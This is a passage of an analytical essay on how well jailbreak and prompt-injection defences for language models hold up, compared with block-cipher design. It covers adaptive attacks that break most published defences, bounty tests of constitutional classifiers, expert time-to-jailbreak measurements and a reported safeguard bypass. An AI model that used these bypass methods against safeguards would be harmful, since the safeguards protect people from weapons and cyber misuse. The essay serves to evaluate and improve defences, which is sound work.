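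An attack family held out from the defence may still have been part of the underlying model's earlier training. Researchers published the five held-out searches between 2019 and 2023, before Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Google released Gemma 3 in 2025, so either company could have trained its model against them. Developers rarely publish all their safety data, so outside researchers usually cannot rule this out. A cleaner test would use attacks published after the developer had finished training the model.

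Most of these attacks come from academic papers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) notes that earlier work relied mainly on such attacks, and takes most of its own 28 jailbreaks from experienced testers who attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the request and the answer with an encoding. None of the nine categories in the *AttentionSwitch* test is specifically for encoded requests, so its high average gives little information about encoded attacks.

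### Are new jailbreaks made from old ones?

If new jailbreaks mostly reuse old techniques, the overlap between training and test attacks is less of a problem, because real-world attacks overlap with earlier ones in the same way. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones, where a skill is a single tactic, such as making a request look academic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a method for testing models, also says that a typical jailbreak combines several techniques.

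Dabas and colleagues analysed 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. They used an automated process to compare harmful requests with their jailbreak versions and extract 16,901 examples of skills. Many were near-duplicates, so they compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills. A language model wrote a description of each.

In dictionary learning, the general technique behind this step, each item is a list of numbers, and the aim is to reproduce it by adding up a few entries from the dictionary:

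s ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₉₇d₃₉₇

Here s is a skill, each d is an entry, and each weight w measures how much that entry contributes. Most of the weights must be zero, because otherwise 397 entries could reproduce almost anything and a good match would mean little.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* built its dictionary only from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024, then tried to reconstruct the skills in later attacks. Splitting attacks by date is fairer than choosing families arbitrarily, because real defenders also have only past attacks to work from. According to the project page, reconstructing a later skill took five to seven dictionary entries on average. As the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, a score for how well it explained later skills rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as evidence that attacks were becoming less novel.

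They then used the dictionary for training, combining several skills to disguise a harmful request and teaching the model to refuse the result. On Llama 3.1 8B and another small model, Zephyr 7B, this reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and kept over-refusal low. The trained model also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, with a similar rate of over-refusal. Covering more skills helped more than just adding data, and defending against complex attacks required training on combinations of more skills.

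The training results support the practical claim that training on a wider range of combinations protects against more attacks. The evidence that new jailbreaks are not really new is weaker. A later skill that takes five to seven earlier ones to reconstruct is hardly a copy of any of them. There are also about 80 billion ways to choose five entries from a dictionary of 397, so even a defender who knows every entry can train on only a tiny fraction of the combinations. The dictionary may also fit later jailbreaks only because its descriptions are flexible enough to fit many things. Testing how well it explains ordinary persuasive writing would help check this. If it did so equally well, its success with later jailbreaks would be weak evidence that they are not new.

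Many new attacks on ciphers could also be called recombinations. The boomerang attack joins two ordinary differential characteristics, higher-order differential cryptanalysis takes differences of differences, and the attack on eight-round FEAL combines differential and linear cryptanalysis. The slide attack, which exploits rounds that are too similar, fits the description less well.

Attacks built from known techniques have still broken ciphers. The designer of COCONUT98 had proved that it resisted ordinary differential cryptanalysis, but the boomerang attack, which combines differentials, broke it. A new jailbreak that combines known skills could likewise get past a model that refuses each skill separately. Training on combinations of skills is meant to prevent this, and the results suggest that it does so at least partly.

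However, the jailbreak study covers a short period. Its latest attacks appeared about three and a half months after the cutoff date, and their creators could draw on much the same published work as the creators of the attacks in the dictionary. In cryptanalysis, the boomerang attack came nine years after the publication of differential cryptanalysis, and breaking MISTY1 took about twice as long.

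## Do the defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

Most of the held-out jailbreaks in these tests were published before the defence existed, so their creators could not have designed them to defeat it. A determined attacker will study the defence first and change method when an attempt fails. Most published defences do badly against such attackers. A few commercial systems do much better, mainly because their developers have added other safeguards around the model.

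### What a static test can show

Passing a static test shows only that the attacks in it fail. If a model refuses all 300 attacks in a collection, that is good evidence that no more than about 1% of attacks from the same source would succeed. But attackers can try attacks from other sources, and even a 1% success rate gives little protection against someone persistent. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

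In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge a defence by the strongest attacker it might face. They criticise two common shortcuts. Some researchers reuse published collections of attacks that worked on older models. Others run automated attacks with little computing power and without adjusting them to the defence.

Research on image classifiers had the same problem earlier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, from 2020, examines defences against images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers kept proposing defences tested only against static and fairly weak attacks, and stronger attacks soon got past them. No single strategy would have defeated every defence in the paper, so the attackers had to tune their methods to each one.

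Even when a defence passes an adaptive test, this shows only that certain people failed to break it with the time and tools they had, not that it is secure. Confidence in the AES cipher rests on the same kind of evidence, but from decades of failed attempts to break it.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 recent defences and presented the results in 2026 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. Some methods were automated, and the researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They followed each defence's original test procedure, sometimes adding other benchmarks, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

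Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which a third party supplies hidden instructions and the user is usually the victim.

| Defence | Approach | Threat | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
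|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasises the user's task in the prompt | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on existing attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on existing attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on existing attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
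| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 76–95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |

The three defences that train on existing attacks are the most relevant to the warning. MetaSecAlign shows the difference between static and adaptive tests most clearly. Attacks succeeded a reported 2% of the time on a static benchmark, while an adaptive attack in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time. MELON's results give some idea of how much it helps to know the defence. Attackers succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

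Circuit Breakers is the only one of the three that concerns jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary refusal training, it changes the model's internal representations to prevent harmful answers. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that people publicly broke this method within hours of its release. This group therefore provides strong jailbreak evidence about one defence, but little about how other kinds of training would do.

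Nasr and colleagues write that existing attack ideas were enough when they applied them carefully to each defence. Most of these failures are therefore more like that of s2-DES, the redesigned DES that fell to an attack its designer had meant to stop, than that of a cipher broken by an unforeseen attack. They show that a model can do well against examples of an attack without resisting the underlying method.

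*The Attacker Moves Second* presents training as more promising when it searches for the most damaging attack at every step instead of using a fixed collection of attacks. In image classification, this approach has produced meaningful resistance, but only to the kinds of changes the search covered. The adversarially trained versions of Llama described earlier were similarly vulnerable to natural-sounding rewordings.

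The study was not designed to measure how hard the defences are to break. Its attackers had ample computing power, and some received a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service might not reveal. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors 100%. But a task counted as broken if any of the human competitors succeeded, so the 100% figure gives little indication of what one person could do in an afternoon.

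### First attempts and later ones

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is a benchmark study that compares an attacker's first attempt with what the same attacker achieves over several rounds. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender starts afresh each time. The scenarios concern prompt injection and manipulation of AI agents, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal training.

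Between 0% and 1% of the attacks succeeded on the first turn. Over 15 rounds, the success rate was 8.3% against Claude Opus 4.6, 11.1% against GPT-5.4, and up to 19.0% overall. The defender had no memory, so a long conversation could not have weakened its resistance.

Some of the increase may have come from the extra attempts alone. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attacker learned nothing between them, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. With a 0.5% chance, the figure would be about 7%. Comparing 15 adaptive rounds with 15 unrelated first attempts would show how much of the increase came from learning and how much from repeated tries. Either way, a test that stops after one attempt greatly understates the risk.

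Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The defenders also had different weaknesses. Claude had the lower overall rate of successful attacks of the two models named above, but in one scenario attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for both GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini. That 60% probably comes from only 15 contests, and the researchers give a range of 36% to 80%.

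### Classifiers around deployed models

Companies that run their own models can add separate systems that check conversations and block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The "constitution" is a list of principles describing allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic had Claude generate training examples from this list, then translated some and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers therefore learned partly from known attacks, but their training started from a description of what to block.

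NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also invited outside testers to attack a prototype, and later versions received much more such testing.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions of the defence, including their own implementation of the original design. In a bounty programme, testers looked for a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A strategy that did this for all eight counted as a universal jailbreak.

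| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The original design assessed the answer without the request, and testers found ways to exploit this. Its replacement reads both. The researchers used their existing input classifier with no special training, so the repair added the request as context but no examples of the attacks that had succeeded. Such a repair has a better chance of stopping attacks that nobody has collected yet, because it removes a general weakness.

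The last two versions mainly reduced the compute required. In the production version, a simple probe reads Claude's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues used a static set of about 7,000 exchanges to compare probe designs, then relied on human testers to judge the finished system.

The production version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the numbers are too small to show that it is safer than the others. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty payments between some of the tests. The three newer versions together provide somewhat better evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000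 for the original.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but according to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants had made more than half a million attempts and still missed weaknesses that better-equipped people could find.

This also helps explain how Nasr and colleagues could defeat most defences while Anthropic's testers rarely succeeded. Nasr and colleagues report the share of tasks on which an attacker eventually succeeds, while Cunningham and colleagues report the number of vulnerabilities per attempt. Everyone who tries for long enough can break a system even if its rate per attempt is very low. The systems also differed. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly small and had to recognise hidden instructions that often looked harmless. Anthropic's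 classifiers focus on a few weapons topics and also check the answers.

Some jailbreaks make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with each of two jailbreak techniques. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the gap between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

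### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the experts have found one for every system they have tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems reliably gave forbidden information nearly as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

Some systems now take much longer to break. AISI compared two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025 on requests related to biological misuse. Experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. This suggests that the second model's safeguards worked well against known attacks, but they did not stop a new one.

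AISI credits the progress to several changes, including better safety training, classifiers and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the comparison cannot show how much refusal training contributed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a member of the AISI team, attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment by companies. AISI found that differences in general ability, measured by a science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks among models in a public competition.

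Protection also varies by type of request and by model. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the attackers' skill and tools. As these improve, a system that takes seven hours to break today may take less time later, even if nobody changes it.

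### Claude Fable in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks, but no universal one. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests related to cyberattacks, and none worked. Although the model passed this static test of known techniques, other partners who could try different approaches found a handful of jailbreaks.

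Soon after the release, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards and get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

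Anthropic considers the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, and it says the reported jailbreak got no further than this safety margin. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports another dispute, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed definition of harm.

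Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is rated at the lowest level, even if it gets past every safeguard. A jailbreak can become less severe over time as other tools gain the abilities it provides.

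The scale is useful for deciding which problems to fix first, but it does not measure robustness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, says the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest level, so there may still be less severe ones. The card also says that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, although Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin because of its greater cyber abilities.

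### Patching after an attack

If defenders can notice a new attack and respond quickly, they do not have to stop every attack in advance. Peng and colleagues tested this with six types of jailbreak and three language models. They gave the defence one successful example of each type and had another language model generate up to 1,000 similar attacks from each example. They then trained a classifier on these attacks and harmless requests, and used it to screen inputs.

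New attacks of the same six types became, on average, more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and modified versions of those types became more than 15 times less likely to succeed. Refusals of ordinary requests increased only slightly. Generating extra examples cut the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%.

A simpler defence, which used text patterns to filter inputs, also did well against new attacks of the same types, but it lost much more of its advantage on the modified versions. We would expect this if the patterns depended on the wording of the examples, while the trained classifier had learned something more general.

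The modified attacks, which Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution", were all variants of types that the defence had seen, so the experiment did not test it against an entirely new type of jailbreak. The researchers also chose the modifications themselves, so the test represents an attacker who changes method in one planned way, rather than one who studies the updated classifier and keeps adjusting. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to exploit it.

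Training a repair can be very quick. The NeuroBreak tool described earlier updated a small model in less than a minute. But a company also has to confirm the report of a jailbreak, check that the repair does not block too many harmless requests, and deploy it. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the export controls took effect, but that period included talks with the government and a review of the evidence, so it does not show how long the classifier took to build. Anthropic now says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

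A company can begin a repair only once it knows about the attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that outsiders lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Criminals have no reason to report theirs. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can detect harmful answers after the model gives them, but warn that this may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Patching is more useful against misuse that requires many conversations over a long period.

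### Higher costs and robustness

Timed attempts by skilled attackers can support a claim that a system takes a lot of effort to break, but they can't establish that it is robust, because robustness also covers attacks that nobody has tried. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. AISI's results rule out full robustness for every system it has tested, and Anthropic says full robustness is "probably impossible" for any model.

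Defences that make jailbreaks take longer to find can still prevent a good deal of misuse. Someone acting on impulse may give up after 10 minutes, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. But a universal jailbreak is reusable. If seven hours of work produces a jailbreak that works for 1,000 requests, that is about 25 seconds of work per request, and anyone who receives a copy can use it with almost no effort.

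Fast patching limits this reuse. Suppose that an attacker needs F hours to find a jailbreak, the defender blocks it R hours later, and the attacker then immediately starts looking for another. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

R / (F + R)

Making jailbreaks harder to find does little good if each one remains usable for weeks. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production classifiers took 30 hours to find. If every new jailbreak took that long to find and the defender needed three hours to block it, the attacker would have a working one about 9% of the time. If blocking it took 18 days, the figure would be about 94%. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the attacker works around the clock and that the defender always learns of each jailbreak.

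AISI also argues that imperfect safeguards can give society time to prepare for dangerous abilities. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall over time, so these abilities will eventually become widely available. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay this, which leaves time, for example, to use the same abilities for defence first. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

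The buffer shrinks if another capable model is easier to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of how much it costs to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. An attacker who needs only what all four models can do will choose one that is cheaper to break. Models whose parameters anyone can download are an even harder problem, because users can cheaply remove the refusal training and the developer cannot patch copies already in circulation.

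## How does a fixed cipher differ from learned refusal?

Cipher designers who want more security can add rounds, and can often calculate how much protection the extra rounds give against known attacks. Developers of language models can add training data and filters, but they have no comparable way to calculate how much protection these add. However, they can repair a model after release, which is much harder with a cipher.

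### What another round adds

In *The Cipher SHARK*, Rijmen, Daemen, Preneel and colleagues (1996) describe their cipher SHARK, which has a bound that improves steadily as rounds are added. SHARK treats the 64-bit block as eight bytes. Each round mixes in a round key, replaces every byte using an S-box, and then blends the eight bytes with a linear mapping.

The bound depends on the S-boxes and the blending step. For any input difference, the likeliest output difference of an S-box occurs for four of the 256 possible inputs, so an attacker can predict it with a probability of at most 4/256, or 2^-6. The blending step makes differences spread. If one byte differs before it, all eight differ afterwards, and if two differ before it, at least seven differ afterwards. The two counts always add up to at least nine. Any two successive rounds therefore have at least nine active S-boxes, and the probability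 of a two-round characteristic is at most

(2^-6)^9 = 2^-54

Four rounds of the cipher have at least 18 active S-boxes, and six rounds have at least 27. Rijmen and colleagues compare these results with DES, using twice as many DES rounds because each DES round changes only half the block.

| Rounds of SHARK | Active S-boxes (minimum) | Bound for SHARK | Best characteristic of DES over twice as many rounds |
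|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2^-54 | 2^-9.6 |
| 4 | 18 | 2^-108 | 2^-30.5 |
| 6 | 27 | 2^-162 | 2^-46.2 |

The proposed cipher has six rounds. Its designers assumed that an attack on all six would need a characteristic over only four. Even so, the characteristic's probability of 2^-108 is far too small to help an attacker, who has only 2^64 blocks to encrypt.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the rounds are independent. Rijmen and colleagues calculated their figures for independent, varying round keys and called them only an indication of the safety margin. The 2^-108 bound is an average over keys. For a single key, the probability is either zero or at least 2/2^64, or 2^-63, because if the pair (x, y) follows a characteristic, so does (y, x). The bound therefore implies that no pair follows the characteristic for all but at most one in 2^45 choices of round keys.

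In *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model*, Beyne and Rijmen give an extreme case in which independence fails because a second function undoes the first, so every difference comes back unchanged. For SHARK's S-box followed by its inverse, multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding up the routes predicts that this happens about 0.8% of the time, but it always happens.

Secret round keys between the steps make such an extreme failure unlikely, but real ciphers compute their round keys from one short key. Knudsen and Mathiassen's *On the Role of Key Schedules in Attacks on Iterated Ciphers* reports experiments in which ciphers with complex procedures for computing round keys resisted differential and linear attacks better than those with simpler procedures.

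Cryptanalysts also commonly assume that each key behaves much like the average key. Canteaut and Fruchon's *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours* (2025) points out that this is false in general, and explains deviations in two designs, Midori64 and Scream, that persist over any number of rounds. The assumption can lead cryptanalysts to overestimate or underestimate an attack. Beyne and Rijmen found that several published attacks on reduced versions of newer ciphers do not work, and that most of the others they examined work only for some keys, though they can be made more efficient for weak keys.

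SHARK's bounds also cover only differential and linear attacks. Its S-box is based on inversion in a finite field, and the designers admitted that such a simple algebraic description might "create uneasy feelings", although they knew of no attack that used it. A year later, Jakobsen and Knudsen broke five rounds of a slightly altered SHARK in *The Interpolation Attack on Block Ciphers*. Their attack writes the ciphertext as a polynomial in the plaintext and works out the coefficients from enough known pairs, much as two points determine a straight line. It also worked on up to 32 rounds of a simplified version of the Nyberg-Knudsen cipher, which had a proof of security against differential attacks too. Extra rounds increased the work this attack required, but much more slowly than the differential bound would suggest.

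### Two filters in a row

It is tempting to multiply probabilities for safeguards as well. Suppose that a developer places two filters in front of a model and that each, tested alone, misses 5% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If the second filter misses 40% of the attacks that the first one missed, 2% get past both. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get through and the second filter adds nothing. Testing each filter separately gives the same results in all three cases, so the developer has to test them together.

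Filters trained on similar data are likely to share errors. If 1% of attacks use a form that none of the filters can interpret, adding more filters of the same kind will never bring the share of attacks that get through below 1%. The equivalent in cipher design is an attack that the bound doesn't cover.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, then used the same filter to check the answers to the prompts that got through. The first check missed 34% of the prompts. The second missed between 59% and 67% of the answers that reached it, depending on the model, so between 20% and 23% of the prompts got past both. If the second check had also missed only 34%, about 12% would have got past both. This shows that the first check's error rate is a poor guide to what a second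 one will add. It does not prove that the errors were shared, because judging an answer is a different task from judging a prompt, and some of the answers may have been harmless.

These prompts came from a fixed collection, whereas an adaptive attacker would search for inputs that both filters miss. With a combined error rate of 0.25%, even an attacker who did no better than chance would succeed about once in 400 attempts. If the filters don't change, an input that gets past both will usually keep working.

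Cipher attackers choose their inputs too, and can sometimes make the first round go as they want. After that, secret key bits affect the result, so a pair of inputs that follows a characteristic under one key may not follow it under another. Averages over keys are therefore relevant even when the attacker chooses the inputs. A filter has no secret key, so its average error rate isn't relevant in the same way.

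Adding refusal data is even less like adding a cipher round. Each round works on the output of the previous one, while refusal examples all adjust the parameters of the one model that determines whether a request is answered. If data acted like rounds, each extra batch would cut the attack success rate by a similar factor, for example from 20% to 2% and then to 0.2%. The experiments described earlier show no such pattern. Hu and colleagues found that extra rewordings improved protection only when they worked well as attacks, and adding jailbreaks to the training data of *AttentionSwitch* made almost no difference.

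A separate check that looks at different evidence is a closer counterpart to a cipher round. A classifier that checks the model's answer may catch an attack whose disguise got past the model, because the disguise need not appear in the answer. Developers have to measure whether the classifier's errors are close to independent of the model's, preferably with attackers trying to defeat both.

### Changing a table and changing a model

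When a designer changes an S-box, all the effects follow from the new table, and they can be large. If SHARK's eight S-boxes share one table, swapping two of its 256 entries would change the encryption of roughly 31% of all blocks with the round keys held fixed, because each block involves 48 lookups. But a computer can, in a fraction of a second, list every difference the new table produces. SHARK's designers also chose a structure in which replacing one set of S-boxes with another of equivalent non-linearity doesn't change the measured resistance to differential and linear attacks.

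Designers can still misjudge how a change affects the whole cipher, as Kim did with s2-DES. But the tables contained all the information, so Knudsen could find the mistake by analyzing them.

A training example can change a model's answers to inputs that look nothing like it. A training step on an example x adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on x. The loss on some other input z then changes by approximately

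change in ℓ(z) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z)

η is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ℓ lists how quickly the loss changes with each parameter. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the total is positive, learning to refuse x also improves the model's behaviour on z, which may be a jailbreak that nobody has written yet. If the total is negative, behaviour on z gets worse. For example, the model may become less likely to help when z is a harmless request.

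Earlier experiments found both effects. *AttentionSwitch* learned to stop most jailbreaks from training on plain harmful requests alone, while one of Xue and colleagues' models began refusing school maths problems. A developer can calculate the change for any input already collected, but not for the uncollected inputs that matter most for security.

Because refusal is learned, training on known attacks may teach a model something that also defeats unknown ones, such as recognising a harmful request despite its wording. But the training can also damage behaviour that the developer did not think to test, and analysts have no table in which to look up the damage.

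### The goal and the key

Cryptographers can state what a block cipher should do without deciding what anyone will use it for. With a random secret key, it should be practically impossible to distinguish from a permutation chosen at random. They measure an attacker's success at telling the two apart by

advantage = |P(attacker says "cipher" | cipher) − P(attacker says "cipher" | random permutation)|

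A cipher meets the standard if no attacker with feasible computing power gets an advantage noticeably above zero. Nobody knows how to prove this for AES, but people can agree on whether a proposed attack succeeds.

Refusal training has no such target. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm has no formal definition, which makes jailbreaks harder to study than earlier attacks on machine learning. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could limit themselves to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and they succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. Even that narrow problem remained largely unsolved after a decade. With language models, almost any text is a permitted attack, and someone has to judge whether the answer counts as a success.

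If another language model makes this judgement, an attack may fool the judge as well as the model under attack, so a real success goes uncounted. And as Rando and colleagues point out, a defence that blocks whatever the judge labels unsafe will get a perfect score by definition.

Researchers can work around the lack of a definition by measuring compliance with a particular policy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats a prompt as unacceptable if the organisation running the system has a policy against it. This gives researchers something to test, but a model could follow a bad policy perfectly, and the policy's wording has to cover cases its writers did not foresee.

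A cipher has no equivalent of over-refusal. Its users can decrypt every message whether it has 10 rounds or 20, so adding rounds for security only takes more computing time. A model that refuses more requests may be harder to misuse, but it also becomes less useful. The developer has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that can look very similar, and some harmful requests can be split into questions that are each harmless.

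Learned refusal has no key, and this difference may matter even more. Cryptographers usually assume that attackers know everything about a cipher except its key, so legitimate users' only advantage is having that key. A student and a criminal may ask a chatbot the same question. The developer can verify some users' identities, but that safeguard is separate from refusal training.

Rando and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard even to define what a language model must never say. They are answering the argument that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than defending an image classifier, because in every context the classifier has to give the right label, while the model only has to avoid certain answers. For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems that researchers can define exactly. Cryptanalysts already have such problems in versions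 of ciphers with fewer rounds, where anyone can check an attack and compare it with earlier ones.

### What counts as failure

The attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is a break by the usual definition, although it is only about four times faster than trying every key. Developers of model defences use a much more lenient standard. With *AttentionSwitch*, about one attack in 29 still succeeded, which is a good result for the field.

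These figures measure different things. The AES attack would reveal the whole key, and so every message encrypted with it. A successful jailbreak may produce only one answer, possibly of little use. Cryptographers can also compare any attack with the work of trying every key. Refusal training has no such benchmark, although the difficulty of getting the same help elsewhere could serve as a rough one. Anthropic's severity scale is a step toward this because it rates how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do.

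Cryptographers' strict standard lets them recognise a weakness while the attack is still impractical. A 3% attack success rate on a static test gives no such warning, because the same defence might fail 90% of the time against an attacker who adapts. Rando and colleagues accepted in 2025 that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but thought that resistance to the worst attacks had barely improved. The time AISI's experts needed to jailbreak models rose from minutes to hours, which is evidence of some progress against skilled attackers since then, at least on a few well-protected topics.

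Ciphers are held to a stricter standard than models, so comparing their records directly makes ciphers look too weak and models too strong. By a practical standard, many of the ciphers counted as broken by new attacks would be successes. DES survived linear cryptanalysis, and the integral attack never put MISTY1 in danger. The Nyberg-Knudsen cipher and COCONUT98 would still be clear failures. By the cryptographers' standard, every model AISI has tested would count as broken.

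### Repairs after release

A widely used cipher is hard to replace. NIST published AES in 2001, and the cipher has not changed since. Both ends of a connection have to use the same algorithm, and some devices that contain it cannot be updated. Replacing the cipher also does not protect old messages, because an attacker who stores encrypted traffic today can read it in 20 years if a practical attack appears by then.

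A company that hosts its own model can retrain it, add a classifier or suspend a user, and a fix reaches all users at once. It can also monitor for attacks and respond quickly, without having to anticipate every one. These defenses have no real counterpart for a cipher already in use. This is probably the strongest reason for developers of hosted models to worry less about the warning from cipher design. Still, the company cannot take back a harmful answer, just as a new cipher cannot protect old messages.

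Frequent repairs also make it harder to build confidence in a model. People trust AES because cryptanalysts have spent 25 years attacking the same cipher. A model that changes every few weeks cannot build up the same kind of record, because a test of last month's version may not apply to this month's. Its developer can still gain experience defending successive versions. Rando and colleagues complain that companies often change hosted models without saying so, which makes it hard to reproduce results or measure progress.

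When a company releases a model's parameters, it loses most of its ability to repair the model, because people can keep using the old version even if the company publishes a better one. This makes a released model closer to a cipher, since the company has to get the defence right before release. But the model is harder to protect, because someone with a complete copy of AES still can't read a message without the key, while someone who downloads a model has both the safeguards and the knowledge they are meant to protect. Rando and colleagues note that this person can always edit the parameters in principle. Some researchers are trying to make models whose safeguards survive further training, but they have to defend against attackers who can change the model as well as the input.

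### What proofs say about filters

Cryptography has also supplied arguments that some model defences must fail. Ball and colleagues prove a limit on input filters using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The standard example asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

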